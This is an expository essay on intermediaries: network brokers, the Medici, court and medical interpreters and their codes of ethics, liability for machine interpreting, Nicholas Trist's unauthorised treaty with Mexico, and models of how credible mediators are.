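Burt had guessed that brokers would lose their advantage if others copied them. Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt tested this in 2008 with a mathematical model in which everyone adds and drops links to get the lowest possible constraint. Most of the networks the model settled on spread the benefits evenly. Typically, people ended up in two groups, with each person linked to everyone in the other group and nobody in their own. The smallest case is four people in a ring, each linked to two people who do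 not know each other. All four have a constraint of 0.5. Each person is a broker between two others, but those two can also reach each other through the fourth person.

A different model gives the opposite result. In *Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005), people earn money from exchanges and pay a share to anyone they have to go through. They form links partly to earn such shares and partly to avoid paying them, yet they end up in a star, with one person in the middle of every exchange. This is probably because a star lets everyone else reach the whole group through a single link. Both patterns appeared in *Large Scale Experiments on Networks* (Moisan, Choi and Goyal), where groups of 8 to 100 people formed their own links and the networks became either centralised and unequal or dispersed and equal. So competition between would-be brokers does not reliably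 remove their advantage.

Some brokers give up the advantage voluntarily. *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation* (Obstfeld, 2005) contrasts Simmel's third party with a *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", who introduces people or helps them work together. In the engineering division of a car maker, people who liked to connect others were more involved in innovation. So were people in dense networks, although Burt's theory predicts that they would do worse.

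The two studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. Burt asked for an idea, which one person can have alone, while Obstfeld looked at involvement in innovation, which usually takes many people's cooperation. In Burt's formula, a broker who introduces two of her contacts loses part of her advantage. The formula leaves out what she gains from their gratitude and from their being able to work together.

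### Traders whom nobody can avoid

In *Trading in Networks*, Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2014) ran an experiment with students at University College London to find out how much position alone is worth. In each round, a computer picked two points in a network as the buyer and seller of something worth 100 tokens. The students at the other points each named a price for letting the trade pass, without knowing the others' prices. The trade took the cheapest route if its prices totalled no more than 100 tokens, and the buyer and seller shared whatever was left.

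In some networks the students formed a simple ring, so there were always two routes. In another, some buyers and sellers could reach the ring only through one trader. Choi and colleagues call a trader "critical" if every route passes through him. They measured the intermediaries' total share of the gains over the last 20 of 60 rounds.

| Routes between buyer and seller | Share taken by intermediaries |
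|---|---|
| Two routes in a simple ring, no critical trader | 5 to 20 per cent |
| Two routes in the other network, no critical trader | 28 per cent |
| Two routes, with one or two critical traders | 62 to 83 per cent |
| One route with two traders, both critical | 96 per cent |
| One route with a single trader | 99 per cent |

When a network had both critical and ordinary traders, the critical ones took most of the money. In one arrangement, a critical trader charged about 50. The trade could then go through either one ordinary trader, who charged about 24, or three, who charged about 8 each. The two routes cost almost the same, so the ordinary traders were competing hard with each other, but the critical trader had no competitors.

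The single trader's 99 per cent share is surprisingly large, because in similar experiments without a network, people who can divide money as they like usually leave the other person noticeably more. Choi and colleagues suggest that a trader in a critical position may feel he has earned the money, although the computer assigned the positions at random.

The critical traders took a large share of the gains but blocked few bargains. About 95 per cent of trades went through in the network that had critical traders, and all of them did in the rings. The completion rates were this high because everyone knew that the goods were worth 100. A broker who has to guess, like the one in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, loses some sales. When Choi and colleagues hid the value from the traders in a second version, trades were harder to complete through longer chains, especially those with several critical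 traders.

A trader can be on most routes without being critical, and one alternative route may be enough to hold his price down even if few people use it. In the ring networks, about a third of trades took the longer route when the two routes differed in length. The Sō of Tsushima were close to critical between Korea and Japan after 1598, whereas Mavrocordatos was one of several channels between the Ottomans and their enemies in 1698.

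Position may matter less in larger networks. In *Trading in Complex Networks*, Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a similar experiment on more complicated networks and found that a trader's location did not much affect the price. Traders on the cheapest route raised their prices, and those left out lowered theirs. The two results are compatible if complicated networks usually have a route around any one trader.

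### The Medici

The Medici made themselves hard to avoid in Florence. Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, took control of the state in 1434, and his family dominated it for three centuries. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, used a detailed history by Dale Kent to map nine kinds of tie, including marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships, among 92 elite families.

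According to the records, the Medici side and its opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, were about equally wealthy. Median family wealth was 20,874 florins on the Medici side and 21,053 on the other. The Medici had more new families among their supporters, but they also had many old ones. Contemporaries nevertheless described the conflict as one between rising new families, led by the Medici, and the old rich.

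The two sides differed much more in how their members were connected. The Medici married into old, wealthy families from other parts of the city, and did business with newer families in their own quarter. With one exception, they did not do business with the supporting families they married into, although they had both kinds of tie with some non-supporters, such as the Bardi. The leading oligarchs married into about 40 per cent of the families they did business with. The old families among the Medici's supporters despised the new ones and seldom met them, so the supporters had few ties to each other. Most could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici. Of the families in this position, 93 per cent joined the Medici party.

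This helped the Medici in the final confrontation. Rinaldo Albizzi, the oligarchs' leader, called his supporters to a piazza one September morning to seize the city hall. Only some came, and while he sent for more men, they consulted each other, changed their minds and drifted away. The Medici's supporters went straight to defend the building, although Cosimo was in exile in Venice. Padgett and Ansell argue that the oligarchs had too many leaders of equal rank, all talking to each other, whereas the Medici's followers had only one family to listen to.

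The 93 per cent figure probably overstates the effect a little. Kent identified the Medici's supporters mainly from private letters to and from the family, so families with close ties to the Medici were more likely to be identified. Padgett and Ansell used only marriages and business ties to predict who would join, because friendships and political favours could have resulted from joining the party. Marriages and business ties changed slowly and usually had other motives, so they are better evidence that the network came first.

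Padgett and Ansell also try to explain how Cosimo stayed in control. A ruler needs to look impartial, like a judge, but also wants to get his own way, like a boss. Cosimo hardly ever gave a public speech and held high office only for short terms. When people begged him to act, he usually promised to look into the matter and said little else. Nobody was sure what he wanted, so people tried to guess and please him. Padgett and Ansell doubt that he planned any of this. They think the party formed around him and that he discovered how powerful it was only during a war with Milan.

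### Neutrality and influence in American health policy

Fernandez and Gould found a similar pattern in Washington. Their 1994 study, *A Dilemma of State Power*, examined which of the five roles gave organisations influence over national health policy. It used interviews that the sociologists Edward Laumann and David Knoke had organised with government bodies, professional associations and other groups in the field. Each organisation named the others with which it regularly discussed health policy, and Fernandez and Gould used the answers to count how often each organisation stood between two others in each role. They measured influence from another question, in which each organisation named those it considered especially influential. The data also covered whether an organisation had taken public positions on the policies under debate.

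Brokers tended to have more influence, but some brokerage roles gave government bodies influence only if they took no public position. This is probably because a broker depends on what people are willing to tell it. Suppose a federal agency carries proposals between a doctors' association and an insurers' association. Both will speak fairly freely as long as they think the agency has no favourite. If it sides publicly with the doctors, the insurers have a reason to tell it less and look for another channel.

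The dilemma in the title is that a government body could gain influence by standing between others and looking neutral, but risked losing that influence if it openly used it to get the policy it wanted. It could still use its position quietly, for example by choosing which proposal to pass on first or how to describe one side's objections to the other.

The study measured influence by reputation, which may overstate the power of a body that everyone talks to. Influence could also be the cause of an agency's public silence rather than the result, since an agency that usually gets what it wants has less need to state its wishes in public. The most serious weakness is that the study could not distinguish agencies that had no preference from those that kept their preferences private, and the organisations that dealt with them may not have been able to either.

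## Rules and training meant to make interpreters neutral

A judge who cannot understand what an interpreter says will find it hard to tell whether the interpreter is neutral or only appears to be. For almost five hundred years, governments have dealt with this mainly by limiting what interpreters could gain. They fixed interpreters' pay, banned gifts and required oaths, and later added examinations and training.

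### The Laws of the Indies

Spain governed its American colonies partly through high courts called *audiencias*, where Spanish judges heard Indigenous people through interpreters. *Leyes de Indias* (2007), by a translation research group in Barcelona, reprints fourteen laws the Crown issued about these interpreters, ten of them in 1563. By 1537 the Crown had heard that when Indians testified, confessed or signed documents, interpreters were reporting things the Indians had not said, and that many Indians had suffered injustice as a result.

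From 1563 each interpreter had to swear to translate "clearly and openly, without concealing or adding anything" and to favour neither party. He could keep nothing beyond his official pay. Philip II also forbade him to accept presents from anyone with business before the court, even food or drink offered freely. An interpreter who took money had to return it, pay a penalty of seven times the amount and give up his post. A man caught with a bribe of ten pesos would end up seventy pesos poorer, so the bribe was worth taking only if his chance of getting caught was below about one in eight, even before counting the loss of his job.

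People usually pay bribes in private, so the king tried to keep interpreters away from litigants. Interpreters were not allowed to listen to Indians' cases at home or anywhere else outside court, and had to bring the Indians straight to the judges. This rule would have forbidden the kind of visit that Hampâté Bâ's mother made to Babilen Touré in French Soudan. An interpreter who broke it was fined three pesos for a first offence and six for a second, and lost his post at the third. Interpreters were also not allowed to draft Indians' petitions, plead their cases or go into business with them.

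Part of his pay varied with the work. He earned two *tomines* (a quarter of a peso) for each witness who had to answer a long list of questions, and one if the list was short. When the court sent him out of town, he earned two pesos a day. He therefore earned more from a case with many witnesses, but the verdict did not affect his pay.

The Crown also imposed outside checks on interpreters. Governors had been appointing their own servants as interpreters, some of whom did not understand the language, so a later law required an examination and the approval of the Indian community. The law of 1537 had already let any Indian appearing before a judge bring a Christian friend to check the interpreter's version. Teedyuscung had to break off talks at Easton in 1757 to get a similar check on Pennsylvania's clerks.

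These laws are poor evidence of what happened in court. The Crown had forbidden travelling interpreters to take goods from Indians as early as 1529, and the longer list of prohibitions in 1563 suggests that the problem persisted. But the rules did address real problems. Giambruno points out in *The role of the interpreter* that each of the fourteen deals with an issue that legal interpreters still debate.

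### From Nuremberg to modern codes

When the Allies tried the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946, they needed to work in English, French, German and Russian at once. Interpreters sat behind glass, listened through headphones and translated while the speaker was still talking. A monitor followed their work and could flash a light to slow the speaker down. Staff later checked the transcript against sound recordings.

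These arrangements limited the interpreters' power in a way an oath could not. At Easton in 1758, Weiser and Montour had time to decide that the council should not hear an angry speech. An interpreter a few seconds behind the speaker can hardly do that. Many people at Nuremberg also knew two of the languages or had the original documents. In March 1946 the American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, confronted Hermann Göring with a German paper that supposedly planned the "liberation" of the Rhineland. Göring pointed out that the German text was about clearing the river Rhine.

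The Nuremberg trials helped make simultaneous interpreting a profession. Its international association, AIIC, has promoted standards since 1953, according to its *M.A.S.T.E.R. the Message, not the Code*. The 2018 version of AIIC's *Code of professional ethics* (2014) binds members to "the strictest secrecy" about any closed meeting and forbids them to profit from what they learn there. Members must not normally work alone in a booth and must ask for documents in advance. But the code has no article on accuracy or impartiality. Conference delegates often have colleagues who know both languages and would notice a bad translation, but they may never find out who leaked a secret.

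In 1970 a US federal appeals court ruled that New York had given Rogelio Negrón, who spoke almost no English, an unfair trial for murder. Most of the witnesses against him had testified in English, and during breaks an interpreter working for the prosecution had only summarised their testimony. The Court Interpreters Act of 1978 made the head of the federal courts' administrative office responsible for setting standards and certifying interpreters for cases that the federal government brings.

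The *Code of Ethics* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out the duties of contract interpreters in the federal courts. Most of these duties have a close equivalent in the Spanish laws.

| | Spanish America | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Without concealing or adding anything" | "Without altering, omitting, or adding anything", and correcting any mistake noticed during the hearing |
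| Impartiality | No favour to either party | "Impartial and unbiased", with no private conversation with parties, witnesses, jurors or lawyers |
| Conflicts of interest | No business with Indians, and no pleading or drafting for them | Disclosure of "any real or perceived conflict of interest", and no work on a case where one exists |
| Pay and gifts | Official pay only, and no gifts | Pay from the court only, and no gifts from anyone in the case |
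| Confidentiality | No rule | Protection of confidential information, and no public comment on the case |

The federal code makes an exception if no other interpreter is available: the court may let its own interpreter work for a lawyer in the case and accept the lawyer's pay. A shortage of interpreters similarly weakened colonial employers' control over them. Gideon Hawley, for example, had to hire Rebecca Ashley's husband to get her as an interpreter.

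Hospitals work under looser rules. The federal regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, published in the eCFR, requires most American health providers to offer patients a qualified interpreter free of charge. They may use a child to interpret only in an emergency, while they look for someone qualified. An adult relative may interpret if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter but not the relative present. This makes it harder for a controlling husband, for example, to volunteer himself.

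Medical codes also give interpreters more freedom to intervene than court rules do. The 2004 code of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an American body, allows an interpreter to speak up for a patient whose health, well-being or dignity is at risk. A federal court interpreter may not give legal advice or even a personal opinion. According to a glossary from U.S. Courts, conference interpreters take on the speaker's tone and convictions and often adjust the speech.

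### The conduit model

The court code is based on the idea that an interpreter should act as a conduit, putting a speaker's words into another language with nothing lost or added. American courts often rely on this idea when they treat an interpreter's words as the speaker's own statement. If the idea were accurate, an honest interpreter who knew both languages well could not distort anything.

Cecilia Wadensjö, a Swedish linguist, challenged the idea of the neutral interpreter in her 1998 book *Interpreting as Interaction*. She had recorded Swedish officials and medical staff talking to Russian speakers through interpreters, and found that the interpreters also managed the conversation. They decided when to interrupt a long answer, asked speakers to explain what they meant and affected whose turn it was to talk. They could hardly avoid this. If a policeman and a suspect speak at the same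 moment, for example, the interpreter has to choose whom to translate first, and the other speaker may have to start again or give up.

For *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), Susan Berk-Seligson recorded more than a hundred hours of proceedings in American courts that used Spanish interpreters. The interpreters often lengthened witnesses' answers, for example by turning fragments into full sentences or adding hesitations and polite phrases. To test whether an interpreter's wording changed how jurors saw a witness, she played recordings of testimony to more than five hundred mock jurors. The witness's Spanish was the same each time, but the interpreter either kept the witness's polite forms of address, such as "sir", or left them out. Jurors who heard the polite version found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy.

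The experiment isolates the effect of a missing "sir", a distortion that would be very hard to notice in a real trial. The interpreter had no reason to harm the witness, and a listener who checked the facts of the testimony would have found nothing wrong. The mock jurors rated the witness but did not decide a case, so the experiment does not show that the omission changes verdicts.

In American hospitals, interpreters also chose what to pass on. Davidson (2000), in *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper*, studied staff interpreters who worked between English-speaking doctors and Spanish-speaking patients in internal medicine. The interpreters helped decide which of a patient's complaints were medically relevant, and therefore which reached the doctor. They also answered some of the patients' questions themselves, sometimes without the doctor's knowledge. Davidson found that they mainly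 tried to keep the interview "on track" and the doctor on schedule. The head of interpreting at one private hospital told him that interpreters were "the most powerful people in a medical conversation".

These interpreters made no money from a patient's diagnosis, but the hospital employed them and they worked with its doctors every day, while they might never see a particular patient again. A busy doctor was also more likely to complain about a slow interpreter than a patient was to complain about a question the interpreter hadn't translated. The court code's rules on gifts would not have changed any of this.

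Interpreters depart from neutrality partly because some ignore their professional code, but also because the code can be hard to follow. Mahdavi interviewed interpreters, patients and staff at two large Australian hospitals and recorded three appointments. The interpreters knew the code and tried to act as neutral conduits, but found it difficult when, for instance, a patient had little education and did not understand medical terms. Such a patient may not understand an exact translation of "hypertension", but an interpreter who explains the term adds to what was said.

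### What training changes

Glenn Flores and colleagues measured more basic mistakes in 2012. They recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. A professional interpreter helped in 20 visits and an untrained person, such as a relative or hospital employee, in 27. The other ten had no interpreter. They counted omissions, additions, substitutions, editorial comments and "false fluency", according to KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*. False fluency means using a made-up word, as when someone said "ear-o" instead of *oreja*, the Spanish for "ear".

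The researchers found 1,884 errors, or about 33 a visit, and judged that 18 per cent could have affected the child's care. That share was 12 per cent with professional interpreters, 22 per cent with untrained helpers and 20 per cent with no interpreter. One of them, writing in Physician's Weekly, gives the example of confusing tablespoons with teaspoons, which would triple a dose of medicine.

Training made an even bigger difference among the professionals. Those with at least 100 hours of it made a median of 12 errors a visit, and 2 per cent of their errors were potentially harmful. The others made a median of 33, and 12 per cent were potentially harmful. Very roughly, the well-trained interpreters made one potentially harmful error every four visits, and the rest made four every visit. Years of experience made no significant difference. An interpreter can repeat a mistake for years if nobody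 listening knows both languages, but a teacher would correct it.

The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. The study covered only 20 visits with professionals, and the best-trained probably made few of the errors, because 12 per cent of all professionals' errors were still harmful. The study also did not assign interpreters at random, so those who sought more training may have been better to begin with.

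*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of such studies, reports that made-up words accounted for 32 per cent of the untrained helpers' errors but only 14 per cent of the professionals'. The share of omissions differed much less, at 46 and 42 per cent. Knowing more vocabulary prevents made-up words, but an interpreter may omit something because he forgot it, did not understand it or thought it unimportant, and the count does not separate these reasons. It also treats every departure from the speaker's words as an error, so it cannot show whether some of the additions helped the patient.

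Rules and training therefore seem to work best against bribery and serious errors. A small study provides direct evidence on errors. Nobody has measured how often interpreters took bribes before and after such rules, so the argument about bribery rests mostly on incentives. An American court interpreter who takes a litigant's money risks a career, and the other side's lawyer may well have someone in the room who speaks the language. Interpreters in French West Africa also had salaries and disciplinary rules, but they could legally charge private clients, and few French officials could follow what they said.

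The codes do much less to stop interpreters from choosing what to pass on, changing the tone or favoring the institution that pays them. They forbid all three in principle, since a court interpreter must add nothing, omit nothing and keep the speaker's level of language. But an interpreter who softens an answer or drops a complaint often does so from habit, and neither party is likely to notice. Governments that set up language schools to replace the dragomans of Istanbul had the same problem, because even a loyal interpreter had to choose his words.

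### Does neutrality favour the stronger side?

Some critics object to neutrality itself. Suppose a landlord offers a tenant a new lease through an interpreter who knows that the rent is above the legal limit. A strictly neutral interpreter translates the offer and says nothing about the limit. The tenant signs, and pays more than he would have if he had known about it. This is a distortion even though the translation was correct. The same rule would rarely hurt the landlord, because he probably knows the law or has a lawyer who does.

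In a hospital, the doctor decides what the conversation is about, when it ends and which technical terms to use. Faithful translation leaves these advantages in place. *Interpretation as a form of mediation for the bilingual dialogue* therefore examines whether mediators between migrants and medical staff can make the relationship more equal by strengthening the weaker party.

Defenders of neutrality reply that an interpreter who gives advice may give bad advice, and that neither side can check it. The landlord will also be less open once he suspects that the interpreter is helping the tenant. Davidson's findings also support this reply. The hospital interpreters he studied had already departed from neutrality, mainly for the hospital's benefit, and more freedom might just have let them do so more. Davidson accepts that interpreters can never only repeat what others say, but insists that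 they can still interpret evenly for both sides.

The tenant would be better off with a representative of his own. The Spanish Crown took this approach when it banned interpreters from pleading Indians' cases and appointed separate officials, called protectors of the Indians, to do it. The case for strict neutrality is strong in court, where each side can usually have a lawyer, but weaker in a clinic, where the patient often has nobody else to turn to. An interpreter there can at least say, in both languages, that the patient does not seem to have understood. The doctor can then explain again, and nobody has to trust the interpreter's private judgment of what the patient needed to know.

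### Who answers for a machine's errors

For machine interpreters, professional bodies and regulators have been more concerned with who is responsible for mistakes than with rules against gifts, which are irrelevant to machines.

*AUSIT Position Statement* (Hlavac, 2025) sets out the view of the Australian institute of interpreters and translators that human interpreters are accountable for their work and liable for errors. The institute holds that a firm using AI instead must tell clients, explain what liability comes with the tool and how to seek compensation, and let them switch to a human interpreter at any time. According to Hlavac, most Australian government agencies consider the risk unacceptable when nobody clearly accepts liability.

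According to the statement, machines also do not reproduce tone or emphasis, and they handle dialect and unclear speech badly. Such judgments date quickly, and the government guidelines reprinted with the statement are from 2016 to 2022. The guidelines from the state of Victoria include a warning that a disclaimer is unlikely to free an organisation from responsibility for an automatic translation, and that warning remains relevant however good the machines become.

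Interpreters' associations have a stake in this question because their members could lose work. AIIC's campaign describes AI as "just a tool, not a replacement". In July 2026, *Speaking Up*, from the American Translators Association's Interpreters Division, called AI interpreting a "transformative, and sometimes threatening, challenge". But *Interpreting without intelligence* (2025), in a journal for interpreting researchers, argues that AI may soon approach human performance in spoken translation, and in some cases surpass it.

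The U.S. Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224*, a July 2025 memorandum on making English the official language, urges federal agencies to consider "responsible use" of AI and machine translation to save money. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the memorandum applies only to federal agencies and does not change the duties of state and local health departments and others that receive federal funds.

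The health regulation still makes the provider responsible for offering a qualified interpreter. If the provider uses machine translation for a text that is critical, technical or must be accurate, a qualified human translator must review it. But Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, explains that the federal rules do not make clear whether AI can count as an interpreter. In 2024, officials considered requiring human review of all machine translation but decided against it. That December they advised that in an emergency the review could wait, but that providers should warn patients about possible errors.

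States have mostly asked for disclosure. Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, and California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no human has reviewed. A California bill, AB 1242, would have excluded AI without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter, but a committee held it back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025).

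Human review is also much easier to arrange for a leaflet than for a conversation. A translator can correct a leaflet before the patient sees it, but an interpreter has to listen to the whole conversation to catch a mistake before the patient acts on it, which removes much of the saving. AUSIT's statement also describes an arrangement in which the interpreter monitors the machine but corrects its mistakes only at pauses or after the conversation.

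## Whether intermediaries with nothing to gain still distort bargains

The American diplomat Nicholas Trist decided on his own authority how a war should end, and he lost his career for it. His case is a good test of the assumption behind rules about fees and gifts, that an intermediary who gains nothing will leave the bargain alone.

### Nicholas Trist's treaty

President James K. Polk went to war with Mexico in 1846 over the border of Texas, but he also wanted California and New Mexico. In April 1847 he sent Trist, the chief clerk of the State Department, to join the invading army and offer peace. Trist's instructions called for a border on the Rio Grande and the cession of New Mexico and Upper California. He could pay up to $20 million, according to *The United States and Mexico*, a history of the war.

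The talks that summer failed. Trist annoyed Polk by forwarding a Mexican proposal for a border further north instead of rejecting it, and by befriending the army's commander, General Winfield Scott, whom Polk suspected of wanting to be president. Polk recalled Trist early in October. In a message to the Senate, reprinted in the Miller Center's *Message Regarding Treaty Of Guadelupe Hidalgo*, Polk explained that Trist's presence might have encouraged "delusive hopes".

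The order took about six weeks to arrive. By then a faction that wanted peace governed Mexico, and Trist thought it might soon fall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo* (2026) adds that he feared the next envoy would demand more land than Mexico could accept, which would leave the United States fighting a long guerrilla war. He sent Polk a sixty-five-page letter explaining why he was staying, reopened talks in December and signed a treaty on 2 February 1848. It gave the United States the territory in his April instructions for $15 million, plus the cost of settling American citizens' claims against Mexico.

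Unlike the lords of Tsushima, Trist forged nothing. Polk had his letter, and the Mexican negotiators knew about the recall. But Trist later said he had wanted terms "as little exacting from Mexico" as he could get approved at home, whereas Polk would have expected his representative to seek the most that Mexico would give.

Polk was furious, and by now he wanted more land than he had asked for in April. Two of his six cabinet members advised him to reject the treaty. He sent it to the Senate anyway, because it matched his own instructions and he doubted Mexico would give up more. If he refused it, Congress might stop paying for the war, and a president from the opposition Whig party might then lose what the army had won.

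American Heritage's *Polk's Peace* explains that the Senate's foreign relations committee objected to Trist rather than to his terms. The committee wanted to send a proper delegation to negotiate much the same treaty. Polk called that plan "worse than an idle ceremony". The full Senate voted 44 to 11 against demanding more of northern Mexico, and 35 to 15 against giving up New Mexico and California. It approved the treaty, with some amendments, on 10 March.

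These votes suggest that Trist's border was close to what the American government as a whole wanted, even if Polk wanted more. It is also hard to say how much Polk lost because of Trist. Polk had ordered him home without knowing who would govern Mexico in November. If Polk had known, he might have told Trist to stay but ask for more, and nobody can tell whether Mexico would have agreed.

Trist took away Polk's chance to find out whether he could gain more territory. Suppose Polk valued a larger gain at 100, this treaty at 70 and an unfinished war at 50. He would sign the treaty, but he would also sign one worth 55. A principal's right to reject a bargain therefore protects him only against terms that are worse than no bargain.

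Polk refused to pay Trist's salary and expenses, and Trist lost his job at the State Department and fell into poverty. He did not recover the money until 1871, according to Infoplease's *Trist, Nicholas Philip* (2024). *Teaching With Documents*, from the US National Archives, says Trist had known his defiance would end his career. He may have wanted Scott's good opinion, and Polk believed Trist had become Scott's tool. Trist's earlier conduct also suggests that he badly wanted a treaty. Cohen (2017), in *Correspondence of James K. Polk*, notes that Trist and Scott had tried to get one with a million-dollar bribe.

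### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Trist was supposed to represent one side, whereas a mediator tries to bring both sides to an agreement. Many diplomats think a good mediator should not care what the terms are. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that one side will not believe such a mediator when she warns that the other is ready to fight.

Suppose a government holds a valley worth 100 to it, and a neighbouring country wants a share. Half the time the neighbour is tough and will fight unless it gets 40. Otherwise it is weak and will back down. A fight would leave the government with 30. Conceding would leave it with 60, but refusing leaves it with 65 on average, so it refuses, and half the time there is a fight.

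A mediator has her own information about the neighbour, and that information is right four times in five. If she always reported it honestly, the government would concede when she said "tough" and refuse when she said "weak". It would average 73, and the risk of a fight would fall from one in two to one in ten.

But suppose she cares only about peace. When she thinks the neighbour is weak, there is still a one-in-five chance that she is wrong and that honesty will lead to a fight. If she says "tough" and the government believes her, there will be no fight. So she always says "tough". The government can work out that she would say this about either kind of neighbour, so it still thinks the chance of a tough one is a half. It refuses to concede, and half the time there is a fight that she could have helped to prevent.

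A mediator who is partial to the government can do better. Suppose she feels its gains and losses half as strongly as it does, and would lose a further 50 in a fight. When she thinks the neighbour is weak, a false warning would cut the government's expected payoff from 86 to 60, which she would feel as a loss of 13. The lie would spare her a one-in-five chance of losing 50, but that is worth only 10 to her, so she tells the truth. The government can therefore believe her when she says the neighbour is tough. If she felt its losses only a third as strongly as it does, she would lie and the government would ignore her.

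Kydd's own model allows concessions of any size. With his illustrative values, a mediator who honestly reports that the other side is probably reluctant to fight leaves a 20 per cent risk of war. A lie, if believed, would cut this to about 3 per cent. According to his formulas, she is credible only if she cares about the division at least 78 per cent as much as the party she is advising, so a mild preference is not enough. She must also care no more than about 138 per cent as much, because beyond that she would rather risk a war than see her side give anything up, and would hide that its opponent was tough.

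Kydd illustrates the argument with two negotiations. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned its ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Russia was friendly to Serbia and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the threat.

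These cases support the view that people distrust a mediator who favours their opponent. They provide little evidence about neutral mediators, because neither man was neutral. Kydd also acknowledges a counterargument that Russia no longer sided with Milošević by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

### Replies and tests

Kydd's argument covers only one part of a mediator's job. Mediators also draft proposals, set agendas and sometimes offer money or make threats, and a neutral mediator may do some of this very well. Kydd also assumes that the mediator wants an agreement and that an agreement would reduce the fighting.

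He also assumes that she has some information of her own. If she knows only what the two sides tell her, each has the same reason to bluff to her as to its opponent. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that experienced diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are more effective. Such knowledge can be hard to combine with the right loyalties. Haig knew the British well enough to judge that they would fight, but his long association with them probably also made him sympathetic to their cause.

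A mediator who hopes to work again has a reason to be honest, which Kydd leaves out by considering a single negotiation. But reputation may protect her clients less than one would expect, because it may lead her to give too many warnings. If she wrongly says "weak", the war that follows exposes her mistake, but if she says "tough" and the government concedes, nobody finds out whether the neighbour would have fought. Her clients could catch her only by looking at many cases. An honest mediator in the valley example would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying "tough" ten times in a row, but few mediators handle ten disputes similar enough to compare.

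Some people also tell the truth because they dislike lying. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, explicitly assumes that mediators have no such commitment to honesty. A neutral mediator could be credible if her clients knew that she in particular was committed to honesty.

Economists have also studied mediators who follow a fixed rule, whatever they learn. Such mediators must sometimes allow a conflict they know enough to prevent, to stop both sides from exaggerating how tough they are. Kydd doubts that a human mediator who wanted peace would keep to such a rule.

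In a 2008 study of international crises, the political scientist Burcu Savun found that mediators succeeded more often when they had information about the parties and when they were biased. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's earlier study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the side challenging the status quo did worse if the mediator was its ally. This fits the prediction that biased mediators get concessions from their own side. But many of those mediators were great powers, which could have pressured an ally instead of persuading it.

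Results for international organisations are harder to fit to the theory. *Leanings and Dealings* finds that their mediation in civil wars from 1975 to 2004 was more successful when their members supported both sides than when their members stayed disinterested. Perhaps each side could then hear a warning from a member it trusted. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, distinguishes being even-handed from having an interest in the dispute, and concludes that the combination of the two, rather than either one alone, affects the chance of success.

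None of these studies assigned mediators to conflicts at random. A country with a stake in the outcome may choose disputes it expects to settle, or may put more effort into them. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that a mediator must be neutral to succeed, but does not show that neutral mediators fail because nobody believes them.

### Sending someone with different incentives

A representative whose wishes differ from the principal's can be useful. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains that being unable to give way can be an advantage. Suppose a buyer who would pay up to 100 for a horse sends a servant with 65 and leaves town. The seller, who would accept 60, has to take 65 or keep the horse. If the buyer had gone himself, they might have settled on 80. The servant gains nothing and need not be a good negotiator, but the seller must know that the servant cannot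 pay more.

Schelling's other method is to choose a representative with different incentives. A driver who threatens to sue over a minor accident may not be believed, because a lawsuit would cost him too much. His insurance company is more believable, since it has to protect its reputation for the next claim. Similarly, a principal can delegate a threat to someone whose salary depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the further losses.

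This can go wrong if both sides do it. If the seller has left the horse with a brother who is not allowed to accept less than 90, there will be no sale, although the two principals could have shared a gain of 40. Schelling also notes that some representatives' rewards depend more on whether there is an agreement than on how good its terms are. Such a representative fears a breakdown more than the principal does, so he usually gives way too readily.

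Polk worried about looking too eager, and recalling his envoy might have made him look firmer. Schelling mentions that distance can make instructions hard to change, but in this case distance gave Trist time to ignore his. The recall may have helped Trist, because it gave the Mexicans a reason to settle before someone harsher arrived. A principal is more likely to benefit from a representative whose wishes differ from his own if he knows about the difference beforehand and chose the representative partly because of it. But Polk had picked Trist because he expected him to be loyal.

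### Distortions that need no stake

Trist acted on his own opinion of what a reasonable peace would be, while Kydd's neutral mediator wants an agreement on any terms. Intermediaries with nothing to gain also distort bargains when they make mistakes, follow habits or give in to pressure from whoever is present. Some of these causes can make an intermediary powerful over time, while others only harm the bargain.

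Random mistakes largely cancel out. If an interpreter misstates each price by 5, too high as often as too low, the errors over a hundred bargains will typically leave one side about 50 worse off. A habit that costs the same side 1 each time will cost it 100 over those bargains, and its damage matches that of the random mistakes after only 25. A single mistake can still matter a great deal if it ends up in a treaty, but it gives the interpreter no power, because he does not know he has made it.

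The effects of an intermediary's habits add up, but they do not usually give the intermediary power. The court interpreters who left out a witness's "sir" made the witness less convincing without meaning to, and this gave nobody a reason to fear them or win their favor. The harm depends on how many bargains a habit affects, and an AI system that negotiates for many people at once could affect a very large number. Someone else may also exploit a habit. For example, a lawyer who noticed that one interpreter made witnesses sound rude might request that interpreter for the other side's witnesses.

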